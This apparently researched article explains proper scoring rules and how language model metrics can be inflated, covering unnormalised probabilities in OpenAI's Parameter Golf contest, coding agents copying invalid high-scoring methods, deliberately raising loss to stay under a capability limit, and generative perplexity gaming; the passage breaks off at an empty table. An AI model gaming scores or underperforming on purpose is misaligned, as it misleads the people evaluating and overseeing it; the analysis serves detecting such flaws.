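# Evaluation metrics that a language model can satisfy by shifting probability mass

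## How a score can reward moving probability instead of predicting better

A language model is a program that takes the start of a text and computes how probable each token is as the next one. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, put the vocabularies of modern models at roughly 32,000 to 256,000 entries. The last step, the softmax, rescales the model's raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to 1 over the vocabulary. Probabilities that sum to 1 are normalised, and the probability mass on an outcome, or on a set of outcomes, is the share of that total the model gives to it.

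The probability a model gives a whole text is the product of the probabilities it gives each token, given the tokens before it. If it gives three successive tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, it gives the three-token text a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01. Such products soon become tiny, so researchers take logarithms. The average negative logarithm per token is the cross-entropy loss (about 1.54 here), and the exponential of that loss is the perplexity (about 4.64); lower is better for both.

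Many metrics depend on a model's probabilities. Some, such as perplexity, use the probabilities directly, while others use text sampled from the model or only its most probable answer. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, raising the probability of one outcome lowers that of others. Some metrics can improve after such a shift even if the model has not become better at prediction.

Weather forecasters met this problem long before language models existed. In 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado", of which 96.6% were correct. Tornadoes occurred on only 51 of those occasions, so a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. The geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed this out within two months, as Murphy (1996) recounts in *The Finley Affair*.

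*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) describes how a forecaster who knows the scoring formula may end up "hedging" or "playing the system", because working out how a forecast will affect the score is often easier than working out the weather. Brier proposed having forecasters state probabilities and scoring them with a formula under which honest probabilities do best.

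### Proper and improper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability distribution against the outcome that occurred. The standard treatment is *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), a technical report that became a journal article in 2007. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the distribution Q cannot expect a better score by reporting a different distribution. It is strictly proper if reporting any other distribution gives a worse expected score.

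Two strictly proper rules matter most for language models. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so its negative average is the cross-entropy loss. The Brier score, for a yes-or-no event, is (q − x)², where q is the reported probability of "yes" and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. (Brier's own version adds up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the number.)

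One example is enough to see why both are proper. Suppose that the true chance of "yes" is 0.7.

The expected log score is 0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q). Its slope is (0.7 − q) / (q(1 − q)), which is positive for q below 0.7 and negative above it, so the score peaks at q = 0.7. The expected Brier score is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which equals (q − 0.7)² + 0.21, so it is lowest at q = 0.7.

The linear score is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. If an event has a 0.7 chance of happening and the forecaster reports a probability of q, the expected score is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q. This increases with q, so a forecaster who knows that the chance is 0.7 gets the highest expected score by reporting 1.

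Accuracy counts a forecast as correct if the outcome with the higher reported probability occurs. If an event's true probability is 0.7, any reported probability q above 0.5 has the same expected accuracy, 0.7.

| Reported chance of "yes" | Expected log score (higher is better) | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected accuracy | Expected linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
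| 0.7 (the truth) | −0.611 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | −0.765 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | minus infinity | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Gneiting and Raftery class accuracy as proper but not strictly proper, because reporting the true probability maximizes expected accuracy, but other reports can do so too. If the true probability is 0.7, a model that reports 0.999 has the same expected accuracy as one that reports 0.7. Near the cut-off of 0.5, however, a small change in the report can change expected accuracy a lot. Moving the report from 0.49 to 0.51 raises expected accuracy from 0.30 to 0.70, while the expected Brier score only improves from 0.254 to 0.246.

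The proof also works for probabilities other than 0.7 and for more than two outcomes. Shao and colleagues write out the general case for language models. The expected negative log score equals the entropy of the true distribution, which no model can change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the model's distribution equals the true one. The expected Brier score splits in the same way, but measures mismatch as a sum of squared differences. Raw likelihood is the same as the linear score, and they show that a model scores best on it by putting probability 1 on the most frequent outcome.

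The log and Brier scores have the same best report, but they penalize other reports differently. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 0.6 and divides the remaining 0.4 between two wrong ones. The log score is the same however the 0.4 is divided. The Brier penalty, summed over all three answers, is 0.24 if the wrong answers get 0.2 each and 0.32 if one of them gets all 0.4. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi, 2026) points out that the Brier score favors spreading the error. The log score has no worst finite value, because the penalty is infinite when an event happens that the forecaster gave probability 0.

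### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

A proper score can still improve when a model shifts probability mass, and often should. The Brier score can be split into components to show which part of the score improved.

Sort the forecasts into groups by the probability reported. For each group take the report f, the frequency o with which the event happened in that group, and the group's share w of all forecasts. Write ō for the frequency over all forecasts together. Then

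Brier score = Σ w(f − o)² − Σ w(o − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

The average Brier score within a group is (f − o)² + o(1 − o), by the same algebra as in the 0.7 example. The average of o(1 − o) over the groups is ō(1 − ō) minus the variance of the group frequencies around ō.

The first sum measures errors in calibration, the gap between stated confidence and how often the forecaster is right, and is zero when the two match. The sum after the minus sign measures resolution, which is how well the forecaster's probabilities separate cases whose outcomes occur at different frequencies. The remaining term is the uncertainty of the outcomes, which depends only on the questions.

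For example, a test might have 100 questions split evenly into sets A and B. The event happens 90% of the time in set A and 50% of the time in set B, so it happens 70% of the time overall.

| Report on set A | Report on set B | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
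| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

The forecaster who always says 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between questions. The one who says 1.0 and 0.2 does separate the two sets, but those numbers are so extreme that the Brier score is worse than for always saying 0.7. The forecaster in the last row has the labels reversed, but the resolution is intact, and swapping the labels back would give the best forecasts in the table.

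In a 1971 paper on eliciting probabilities, Leonard Savage described the extreme version of that last case. An expert who always gave a tiny probability to the event that then happened, and to no other event, would be as useful as an omniscient one, though nobody should adopt the opinions of this "perfect fool". Sono's *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* (2006), a commentary on the paper's closing section, quotes the passage.

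Changing the probabilities assigned to the two sets affects only the calibration term, as long as the two probabilities stay different. To raise resolution, a forecaster has to distinguish cases it previously treated alike, and this is the part of the score that most deserves to be called predicting better. Moving from 1.0 and 0.2 to 0.9 and 0.5 is still a real gain, because the stated probabilities now match the observed frequencies. A metric is flawed if it rewards a move away from 0.9 and 0.5, or if it omits resolution, as expected calibration error does, and so gives a constant forecast of 0.7 a perfect score.

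Brier warned in 1950 that a good match between forecasts and observed frequencies is not enough to show how useful the forecasts are, because it also matters how often they approach 0 or 1. In his worked example, ten real rain forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, which runs from 0 (best) to 2. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so forecasting 0.3 every time would have matched the observed frequency but scored 0.42.

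### Metrics of samples, margins and answers

Strictly, "proper" applies only to rules that grade a stated probability distribution. Many language model metrics instead grade a sampled text, the margin between the probabilities of two texts, or a final answer. Such a metric is improper in a wider sense if the model could raise the metric's expected value by reporting, or sampling from, something other than its best estimate of the true distribution.

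Scoring sampled answers instead of stated probabilities changes little. In the earlier example of an event with a chance of 0.7, the model could emit "yes" or "no" and score a point if its answer matches the outcome. If it samples "yes" 70% of the time, it matches with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Under greedy decoding, where it always emits its most probable token, it matches with probability 0.70. These are the linear score's values at 0.7 and 1.0, because the linear score is the average match rate of samples.

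Shao and colleagues needed a metric for a model that produces samples but no explicit probabilities. They draw two samples, award a point for each one that matches the truth, and subtract a point if the samples match each other. The expected score is now 0.58 + 0.58 − 0.58 = 0.58 for honest sampling and 0.70 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.40 for greedy decoding. The penalty turns the linear score into an unbiased estimate of the Brier score (in a version where higher is better). When they trained ordinary language models, a composite metric built on this estimate tracked cross-entropy closely, with a rank correlation of −0.991.

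Hilfiker and colleagues argue that top-K accuracy, which checks whether the correct answer is among the K most probable options, penalises confident errors too little. They also show that hierarchical error distance, a common measure of how far a wrong label is from the right one in a tree of categories, is improper.

Accuracy is still a suitable metric for someone who wants to know how many answers are right. Yates, in a 1982 paper on decomposing the Brier score, made the general point that a rule need not be proper to measure how well a finished set of forecasts corresponds to events, which seems correct. Impropriety causes problems when training, tuning, the choice of a method or competition for rank selects for a better score. This usually happens soon after a language model benchmark is published.

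### Three conditions that properness needs

Even the log and Brier scores lose their guarantee outside certain conditions, and practice breaks all three of the ones below.

**Normalised probabilities.** The proof set the chance of "no" at 1 − q. Without that constraint, a forecaster could report 1 for both "yes" and "no" and get a perfect log score whatever happened. A subtler version of this problem arises with continuous quantities, where forecasters report a density. Its total area must be 1, but its height has no limit. Putting 1% of the probability in a spike 0.001 wide gives a density of 10 there, and making the spike a hundred times narrower raises the density to 1,000. If the quantity can take only certain recorded values, a forecaster can raise the score by putting a narrow spike on each of them. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem emerged in a 2005 contest on predictive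 uncertainty at a workshop of PASCAL, a European machine-learning network. They note that it disappears if the forecaster has to spread the probability over only the possible values.

**Outcomes that the model cannot choose.** Savage gave the example of a geologist whom an oil company asks about a possible well. If the company will drill regardless, any proper scoring rule can grade the geologist's opinion. If it drills only when the geologist is hopeful, a pessimistic report can't be scored, because nobody learns whether there was oil. Savage called this problem ubiquitous, and also listed operations that surgeons never attempted and students whom colleges never admitted. He thought that giving the expert a share in the business might avoid the problem. A language model that writes an answer and then states its confidence in it has even more influence than the geologist, because it has chosen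 the event whose probability it reports.

In the same passages that Sono quotes, Savage observed that a student competing for a single prize wants the best chance of the top score, and that this can differ from wanting the best expected score. Suppose ten forecasters all know that the chance of an event is 0.7, and nine of them report 0.7. The tenth gets the best expected Brier score by also reporting 0.7, but then ties for first place with the other nine. Reporting 0.8 instead worsens the tenth forecaster's expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.22 but gives a 0.7 probability of taking first place alone.

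Some contests grade entries by rank. The Technical University of Denmark's *Predictive Uncertainty Challenge 2026* (2026), a student contest on recognising species in camera-trap pictures, scores entries on four metrics and combines the results by Borda count, which awards points according to an entry's place on each metric. The organisers say they want to favour consistency over entries that do well on only one metric. That aim is sensible, but points for places are not a proper score.

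Milder processing can also make a score improper. Meteorologists often report a skill score, which is the improvement over a reference forecast divided by the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying scoring rule is proper. For skill scores based on the Brier score, the gain from hedging approaches zero as the number of independent forecasts grows.

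### Four strengths of evidence

We can show by arithmetic alone that a metric is improper, but we need empirical evidence to tell whether anyone or anything has exploited it, and that evidence varies a good deal.

Gilbert's reply to Finley is a constructed demonstration. Gilbert calculated what 2,803 forecasts of "no tornado" would have scored, although nobody had issued them. Such a demonstration proves that a metric has a flaw, but doesn't show how often the flaw affects real evaluations.

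In practice, developers can inflate a published score without intending to. They might adopt a sampling method because it produces tidier text, for example, and the metric improves partly because the method also concentrates probability.

Behaviour learned in training goes further, because the metric itself, or something close to it, has produced the exploit. A training run gives a model a great many chances to learn the exploit, and people learn in this way too. Bessler (1989) reported a laboratory experiment in which subjects made probability forecasts under an improper rule. Inexperienced subjects could miss the best strategy in the early periods, but over many periods they behaved as the theory predicted.

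Another kind of evidence comes from competitors, who know the rules and stand to gain. The 2005 contest is the older example. Kohonen and Suomela (2006), who had won on one of its data sets, concluded in *Lessons Learned in the Challenge* that properness is useful but doesn't guarantee that a contest will find the best methods. They preferred a rule that gives credit for probability placed near the true value, which avoids many of the problems with the log of a density. Evidence from competitors shows that an exploit is worth using under real incentives. It is weaker evidence that ordinary training would find the same exploit by chance, since a contestant can read the scoring formula and look for one.

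## Bits per byte in OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest

In the spring of 2026, many entrants in OpenAI's Parameter Golf, a public contest that graded language models by the log score, used "probabilities" that summed to more than 1. One reported a loss just over a third of the lowest loss of any valid entry.

Entrants in OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest had to train a language model in at most ten minutes on eight Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, and its code and compressed weights had to fit into 16 MB together. The score was the model's loss on a held-out part of FineWeb, a large collection of cleaned web text. OpenAI's terms set the dates as 18 March to 30 April 2026, and its *What Parameter Golf taught us* counts more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 people. Entries were pull requests, which are numbered proposals to change the code in a public repository, so most of the arguments about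 which scores were valid are public too.

### From probabilities to bits per byte

The contest measured loss in bits per byte (BPB):

BPB = −Σ log₂ p(token given the earlier tokens) / number of bytes in the text.

The three-token text from the earlier example has a probability of 0.01, so encoding it takes −log₂ 0.01 = 6.64 bits. If the text is 12 bytes long, the model scores 0.55 BPB on it. *Parameter Golf: Six Weeks to Build the Best LLM*, a retrospective on the website of the participant leon2k2k2k, notes that a program that gave all 256 possible bytes an equal chance would score exactly 8. OpenAI's baseline model started at 1.2244.

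Dividing the total loss by bytes instead of tokens allows comparison between models that split text differently. In *Parameter Golf*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) analysed 2,037 pull requests from the contest. The baseline had a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens averaging about 2.4 bytes each, and many later entries had vocabularies of 8,192 tokens averaging about 3.7 bytes. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a loss per token would have made the later entries look worse than they were.

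Entrants could also lower BPB legitimately without changing the model. The baseline's evaluation cut the text into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, so a token had on average only 512 earlier tokens as context. Entrants slid the window forward 64 tokens at a time, which gave each scored token 960 tokens of context. The extra context improved the predictions themselves and lowered BPB by 0.032.

### Why a normalised probability is a code length

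Anyone with a normalised model can use it to compress text. The standard method, arithmetic coding, starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens, giving each a piece as wide as its probability. The encoder keeps the piece for the actual first token, divides it among the possible second tokens in the same way, and so on to the end of the text. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 leave an interval 0.01 wide. A binary number that identifies this interval takes about 6.64 bits, plus an overhead of at most two bits, however long the text is.

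The decoder runs the same model, makes the same divisions, and checks at each step which piece contains the number. This works because the pieces don't overlap. If their widths summed to 1.5, some would have to overlap to fit in an interval of width 1, and the decoder couldn't determine which token a number in the overlap encodes.

A working decompressor would have exposed a false score. The validation text is about 151 million bytes long. At the baseline's 1.2244 BPB, it would compress to 23 MB. At the 0.39 BPB that one entry reported, it would have to fit into 7.4 MB, and the entrant would have discovered the problem when trying to recover the text.

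Entrants only had to report a score from their evaluation code, though, not produce a compressed file. Decoding would also have been slow, because a decoder has to recover each token before it can predict the next, whereas a scoring program already has the whole text. At each position, the scoring program needs only the probability of the token that actually comes next, so an entrant could finish the contest without seeing what the probabilities of all possible tokens added up to.

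### The hashed n-gram cache

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. As the evaluation moves through the text, an n-gram cache counts how often each token has followed each recent context and uses those counts to predict the next token. If a context has come up ten times and "York" followed it nine times, the cache's estimate for "York" is 0.9. Its estimates for all the tokens sum to 1, so they form a valid probability distribution.

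Exact counts for every context take a lot of memory, so entrants used a hash function to assign each context to one of a fixed number of buckets. Unrelated contexts that land in the same bucket share a count, which is called a collision. The caches kept one table for contexts and another for pairs of a context and a next token. The estimate for a token was the count in the pair's bucket divided by the count in the context's bucket.

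Suppose that a context has really occurred n_c times, and that collisions have added about L counts to every bucket in both tables. The context's bucket then holds n_c + L. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the context has V possible pairs. Their buckets hold the n_c real counts between them, plus L false counts each. The estimates therefore sum to

Z* = (n_c + V·L) / (n_c + L).

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, L = 8, and a context has occurred twice, both times before the token A. The estimate for A is then 10/10 = 1, and the estimate for each of the other three tokens is 8/10 = 0.8, so the four estimates sum to 3.4 instead of 1.

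The contest's numbers were much worse. At 2.4 bytes per token, the validation text has roughly 63 million tokens, so a table with a million buckets holds about 60 counts per bucket. With V = 1,024 and L at about 59, Z* exceeds 1,000 for a context that has occurred once or never, and is still 58 for a context that has occurred a thousand times.

Collisions push the ratio towards 1 for whatever token the program looks up. Suppose the neural model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.01 and the cache gave it 0.9. Averaging the two gives 0.455, which reduces the token's loss from 6.64 bits to 1.14. The same blend would have given almost any other token about 0.45 as well, but the program looks up only the actual next token.

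The flaw also makes worse tables score better. Fewer buckets mean more collisions, and with a single bucket in each table every ratio is exactly 1, so the whole text scores 0 bits per byte.

Dividing every estimate by Z* makes the estimates sum to 1 again but removes most of their predictive value. For a context that has rarely occurred, nearly all the pairs' buckets hold about L counts, so the normalised estimates are almost equal. Assigning equal probability to 1,024 tokens gives a score of 10 bits per token, or a little over 4 BPB, far worse than the baseline. Without the division, a cache that gave every actual token a value of 0.97 would score about 0.02 BPB, which would normally mean that 151 million bytes of web text could be compressed to less than 400 kB.

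One participant reran an entry whose results listed a "normalized n-gram" score of 0.3922 bits per byte. When the participant divided the probabilities by their sum over the whole vocabulary, the score rose to 1.5134, worse than the 1.1478 that the entry's neural model had scored without any cache.

The organisers banned n-gram caching on 27 March, nine days into the contest, and applied the ban to entries already submitted. *Return to the Competition*, a participant's newsletter, describes how its author announced a score of 0.9642 and lost it that evening. In pull request 779 an organiser had raised a related objection, that the key for looking up a count included the target token, so the program used the answer to find the number it then scored. This was a problem because the same lookup for the other 1,023 tokens would have returned numbers just as large. Looking up the answer isn't wrong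 in itself, since any scoring program has to find the probability of the token that occurred.

### Spreading a token's probability over its bytes

In late April a second group of entries reported scores of 0.85 to 1.00, according to *Legality clarification*, a participant's query filed as issue 1872. These entries blended the neural model with PPM-D, a version of a 1980s compression method called prediction by partial matching. PPM-D predicts the next byte from counts of what followed the same last few bytes earlier in the text, using at most five bytes in these entries. It predicts a long name well once the name has appeared several times.

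The neural model predicts tokens and PPM-D predicts bytes, so the entrants needed a common unit. If a token had n bytes and a probability of p, they assigned each of its bytes a probability of p^(1/n). These n probabilities multiply to p, so with PPM-D switched off, the total matched the ordinary score exactly, which probably made the method look safe.

But p^(1/n) is larger than p whenever a token has more than one byte and p is below 1. *PPM-D byte-level scoring is not a valid probability distribution*, a report by leon2k2k2k in pull request 1905, gives a toy example. Two two-byte tokens start with "a" and have a probability of 0.25 each, and a single-byte token, "b", has a probability of 0.5. Under the entrants' rule, each two-byte token contributes 0.25^(1/2) = 0.5 to the byte "a", so "a" gets 1 and "b" gets 0.5, for a total of 1.5. The correct probability for each byte is 0.5.

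The correct method adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that fit the bytes so far. The probability of a given next byte is the fraction of that total that comes from tokens continuing with that byte. These conditional probabilities sum to 1 at every step. leon2k2k2k ran the same PPM-D settings with both methods.

| Method | BPB |
|---|---|
| Neural model alone | 1.08335 |
| PPM-D, with each token's loss spread evenly over its bytes | 1.03242 |
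| PPM-D, with conditional byte probabilities | 1.12144 |

An apparent improvement of 0.051 became a worsening of 0.038. The report traces the difference through a single token, " today" (including the space), which the model had given a probability of about 1 in 7,000. The losses below are in nats, the natural-logarithm unit equal to 1.44 bits.

| Byte | Neural loss, spread evenly | Neural loss, conditional | With PPM-D, spread evenly | With PPM-D, conditional |
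|---|---|---|---|---|
| space | 1.476 | 0.008 | 0.054 | 0.015 |
| t | 1.476 | 1.519 | 1.514 | 1.554 |
| o | 1.476 | 2.388 | 1.513 | 2.333 |
| d | 1.476 | 4.939 | 1.580 | 5.006 |
| a | 1.476 | 0.000 | 0.103 | 0.061 |
| y | 1.476 | 0.000 | 0.096 | 0.054 |
| Total | 8.854 | 8.854 | 4.860 | 9.022 |

The model gave nearly all its probability to a space as the next byte and, after "tod", to "ay". Most of its loss came from "t", "o" and "d". Spreading the loss evenly assigned 1.476 nats to every byte, including the three easy ones. PPM-D also gave those three high probability, and the program then gave PPM-D most of the weight, so the mixture appeared to remove more than 4 nats of loss that the model's own byte probabilities would never have produced. The mixture slightly increased the loss on the hard bytes.

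The value for the space also depended on the whole token " today", which a decoder could not have had before decoding the space.

A second participant, Christopher-Lee-McClendon (2026), reached the same conclusion about the even spread. *Audited Byte-Level Neural/PPM-D Mixture BPB = 1.5221 (Full Validation)* marks an earlier score of 0.9949 as invalid and reports a corrected one computed over all 151,078,222 bytes (pull request 1916). The corrected mixture scored 1.5221, slightly better than the 1.5430 of the neural model alone, whereas leon2k2k2k had found that mixing made the score worse. Christopher-Lee-McClendon attributes the disagreement to different variants of PPM-D.

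That gain is less trustworthy because the corrected baseline was probably too pessimistic, which left PPM-D more room to help. The same neural model scored 1.0830 when graded on tokens, and Christopher-Lee-McClendon attributes the jump to 1.5430 to bytes being harder to predict. But an exact conversion can't increase the number of bits, because the probability of a string of bytes is at least the probability of any one way of cutting it into tokens. In the " today" example the two totals agree. leon2k2k2k's loss also holds for only one configuration, which put a heavy weight on PPM-D wherever PPM-D was confident, and a smaller weight might have produced a slight gain. Neither result is close to the gains that the entries had reported.

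### Four conditions, and some other faults

The contest began without a complete set of rules. According to the *Six Weeks* retrospective, participants worked out four conditions for a valid score during the contest, in issue 1017:

1. The probability of a token may depend only on the tokens before it.
2. The probabilities must form a distribution that sums to 1.
3. If the model keeps learning during the evaluation, it must score each piece of text before training on it.
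4. The program scores each token exactly once.

All four follow from asking whether a decoder could do the same. A decoder doesn't have the next token, can train only on text it has already recovered, and can't go back to improve its guesses once it reaches the end. This test allows a model to train during the evaluation on tokens that have already been scored, and the best entries did so.

Both exploits above break the second condition. Several other famous low scores had different causes, and it is easy to lump them together.

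Some entries broke the first condition by looking ahead. They used n-gram statistics to raise the probability of likely continuations, but their code first read the token it was about to predict, to check whether it continued a word. This breaks the condition even if every distribution sums to 1. Participants removed the parts that looked ahead, and the rest of the n-gram component stayed in the final record, so the n-gram statistics themselves were not the problem.

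Another entry lowercased the text before scoring it. The organisers disallowed this in issue 1604 because a decoder could not have restored the capitals. They allowed a later tokenizer that stored the capitals as separate control tokens, which let a decoder restore the original text exactly.

On the contest's last day, leaked validation data led to scores of 1.047 and 1.043 bits per byte, when the valid record was 1.0576. Entrants had been copying a script that prepared the training text, and one of its default settings put 40,000 of the 50,000 validation documents into the training set. The models' probabilities were properly normalised, and a decompressor would have worked with them. They predicted the validation text better because they had trained on most of it, which no check on the arithmetic can detect.

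### How the invalid scores spread

OpenAI reports that it reproduced every entry on the main leaderboard. Rerunning a program catches a made-up score, but an unnormalised scorer gives the same false score each time, so somebody also had to read the code. Hundreds of submissions sometimes arrived in a day, and OpenAI built a bot on its coding agent, Codex, to flag suspicious entries for people to review.

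Coding agents also contributed to the problem. The vast majority of entrants mentioned using them, and many entries were small changes to the leading entry. When an invalid entry got an unusually good score, other agents sometimes copied the idea and built on it. This could happen without any agent intending to cheat, because agents copied what had scored well and unnormalised methods scored best.

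At least some of the people involved clearly didn't know about the error. The entries refuted in leon2k2k2k's report include leon2k2k2k's own pull request 1885, and the report credits the underlying argument to another participant, sharpobject. Christopher-Lee-McClendon also refuted a score that would have led the contest. *Legality clarification*, written by someone with no stake in the entries, checked them against all four conditions but still assumed that the evenly spread values summed to 1 over the 256 bytes. The participant affected by the leak on the last day had found and fixed the bug eight days earlier, but it returned. This looks much more like a mistake that competition selected for than like fraud, although the public record can't rule out that a few entrants understood what they were doing.

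Verified scores fell far more slowly than the headlines suggested, and none went below 1.0. Paudel and Sheshappanavar report that the best verified score by the deadline was 1.058, and OpenAI also accepted a score of 1.057 submitted on 1 May. The *Six Weeks* retrospective gives the final figure as 1.0565, about 14% below the baseline.

Research about the contest may include some of the bad scores. Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared entries with and without each of 84 techniques, and n-gram backoff, a form of n-gram blending, ranked first. Entries that used it scored 0.180 BPB better on average, and 0.080 better among the entries below 1.10. They conclude that the neural model and the n-gram counts hold complementary information. But only 61 of the scores they collected came from the verified leaderboard, and entrants reported most of the rest themselves. They dropped 48 entries below 0.9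 because they suspected leaked data. This removed the most extreme cases but kept any unnormalised scores between 0.9 and 1.1. I expect a good part of the n-gram advantage would disappear if somebody rescored those entries.

An organiser could have caught both exploits by picking a few positions at random and adding up the program's probabilities for every possible next token. A handful of positions is enough to reveal a sum of 1.5 or 1,000. Computing a PPM mixture over all 8,192 tokens at every position would have taken about 38 days on ordinary processors, by Christopher-Lee-McClendon's estimate. The spot check tests only the second condition, while a working decompressor would test all four but require more computation.

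### What a normalised loss still measures

Loss remains informative when the probabilities come straight from a softmax and the test text stays the same. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed loss as a measure that AI developers could share. Like the decompressor test, the proposal starts from the equivalence between better prediction and better compression. The 22 November post also included OpenAI's own record.

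That record covers 13 base models since GPT-3.5. A base model has finished pretraining, in which it learns to predict text, and has had no further training. OpenAI tested all 13 on a fixed set of held-out code from its own codebase. Because the code is fixed, a model can't improve its figure by writing more predictable text, as it could if the figure were the perplexity of its own output.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) for the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats per token a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token therefore rose at an annual rate of about 2% before the change and about 17% after it.

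Even on a fixed text, the chart's values depend on the tokenizer, because they are averages per token, as *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) passes on a concern that the chart may not correct for the change. Suppose a model needs 500 bits for a passage. It averages 2 bits per token if the passage is split into 250 tokens and 2.5 if it is split into 200 longer ones, although it predicts the passage equally well. If the newer tokenizer makes longer tokens, as larger vocabularies usually do, an uncorrected chart would understate the progress before 2026 and exaggerate the factor of seven. The tokenizer change would not by itself produce a steep fall two years later. A chart in bits per byte would not need the correction.

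Mowshowitz also notes that the held-out set is small. He mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, but doubts that it is. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives a more ordinary explanation for the bend: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. If so, the loss really did fall, but the steep slope may not last.

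The loss also doesn't measure what developers add after pretraining. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-5.2 differs little from GPT-4, which is almost three years older, although GPT-5.2 can do much more. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates this kind of improvement for open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same base perplexity, scores on a general capabilities index rose 52% as fast as at the frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models.

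The gap matters because Pachocki wants to use loss to set limits. Developers would agree not to pass a given level on loss and other measurements until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

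A limit would also reverse the incentive, because a developer close to it would want a higher loss, while Parameter Golf contestants wanted a lower one. Normalisation was enough to stop the easiest way of faking a lower loss, but a proper scoring rule doesn't stop a forecaster from deliberately scoring worse. If the developer blended the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over all tokens, giving the uniform distribution a weight of 10%, the probabilities would still sum to 1. The loss would rise by about 0.1 nats per token, equivalent to roughly eight months of progress at the 2026 rate, or nearly five years at the earlier rate. The most probable token would stay the same at every step, and the developer could remove the blend at any time.

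## Generative perplexity in diffusion language models

Parameter Golf measured loss on a fixed text. Researchers usually can't compute that kind of loss exactly for diffusion language models, which don't write from left to right, so they instead grade the text these models write. A model can then improve its score by writing less varied text.

### How diffusion models write text

Most diffusion language models use masked diffusion, which means they learn to fill in blanks. During training, a program hides random tokens in real texts and the model learns to restore them (von Rütte, Fluri et al., *Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion*, 2025). To write, the model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in step by step, often several at once. Other diffusion models start from random numbers, remove the noise over many steps, and then convert the result into tokens.

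A left-to-right model generates tokens in one fixed order, so a text's probability is a single product of conditional token probabilities. A masked diffusion model can fill in the same text in many orders, and the text's probability is a sum over all of them. Even at one token per step, a text of 1,024 tokens has 1,024! possible orders, a number with more than 2,600 digits.

Developers can compute an upper bound on a diffusion model's loss, but they don't know how far the bound is above the true loss. *Open CDLM* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparing two models' bounds isn't enough to tell which model has the lower loss, because this gap can differ between them. If a diffusion model's bound is below a left-to-right model's exact loss, the diffusion model predicts better. If the bound is above that loss, the comparison is inconclusive.

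### Scoring the model's own samples

To measure generative perplexity, researchers have the diffusion model write a few hundred or a thousand texts, then compute the perplexity of those texts with a second, frozen model. The scorer is usually GPT-2 Large, a left-to-right model that OpenAI released in 2019. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (Zekri, Uscidda and colleagues, 2026), for example, scored 256 texts per model this way. Von Rütte and colleagues used Google's newer Gemma 2 9B, and remarked that the metric "has many flaws". The scorer's probabilities are normalised, so the problem with the Parameter Golf caches doesn't arise here.

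Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, set this metric beside ordinary loss. Let P be the distribution of real texts, G the distribution of texts that the diffusion model writes, and R the distribution of the left-to-right model. For any text x, −ln R(x) = −ln G(x) + ln(G(x)/R(x)). Averaging over texts drawn from G gives the entropy of G, which is higher the more varied its texts are, plus the KL divergence between G and R. The same step works for P:

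Loss of R on real text = H(P) + KL(P‖R)

Loss of R on generated text = H(G) + KL(G‖R)

These losses are per text, whereas perplexity uses the loss per token.

In ordinary evaluation, R is the model under test and can't change H(P), the entropy of the data. In generative perplexity, R scores text generated by G, the model under test, so G can lower its loss either by matching R more closely or by reducing its own entropy, H(G).

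Suppose only four texts exist, and R gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. For simplicity, each text is one token long.

| Generator | H(G) | KL(G‖R) | Generative loss | Generative perplexity | KL(R‖G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
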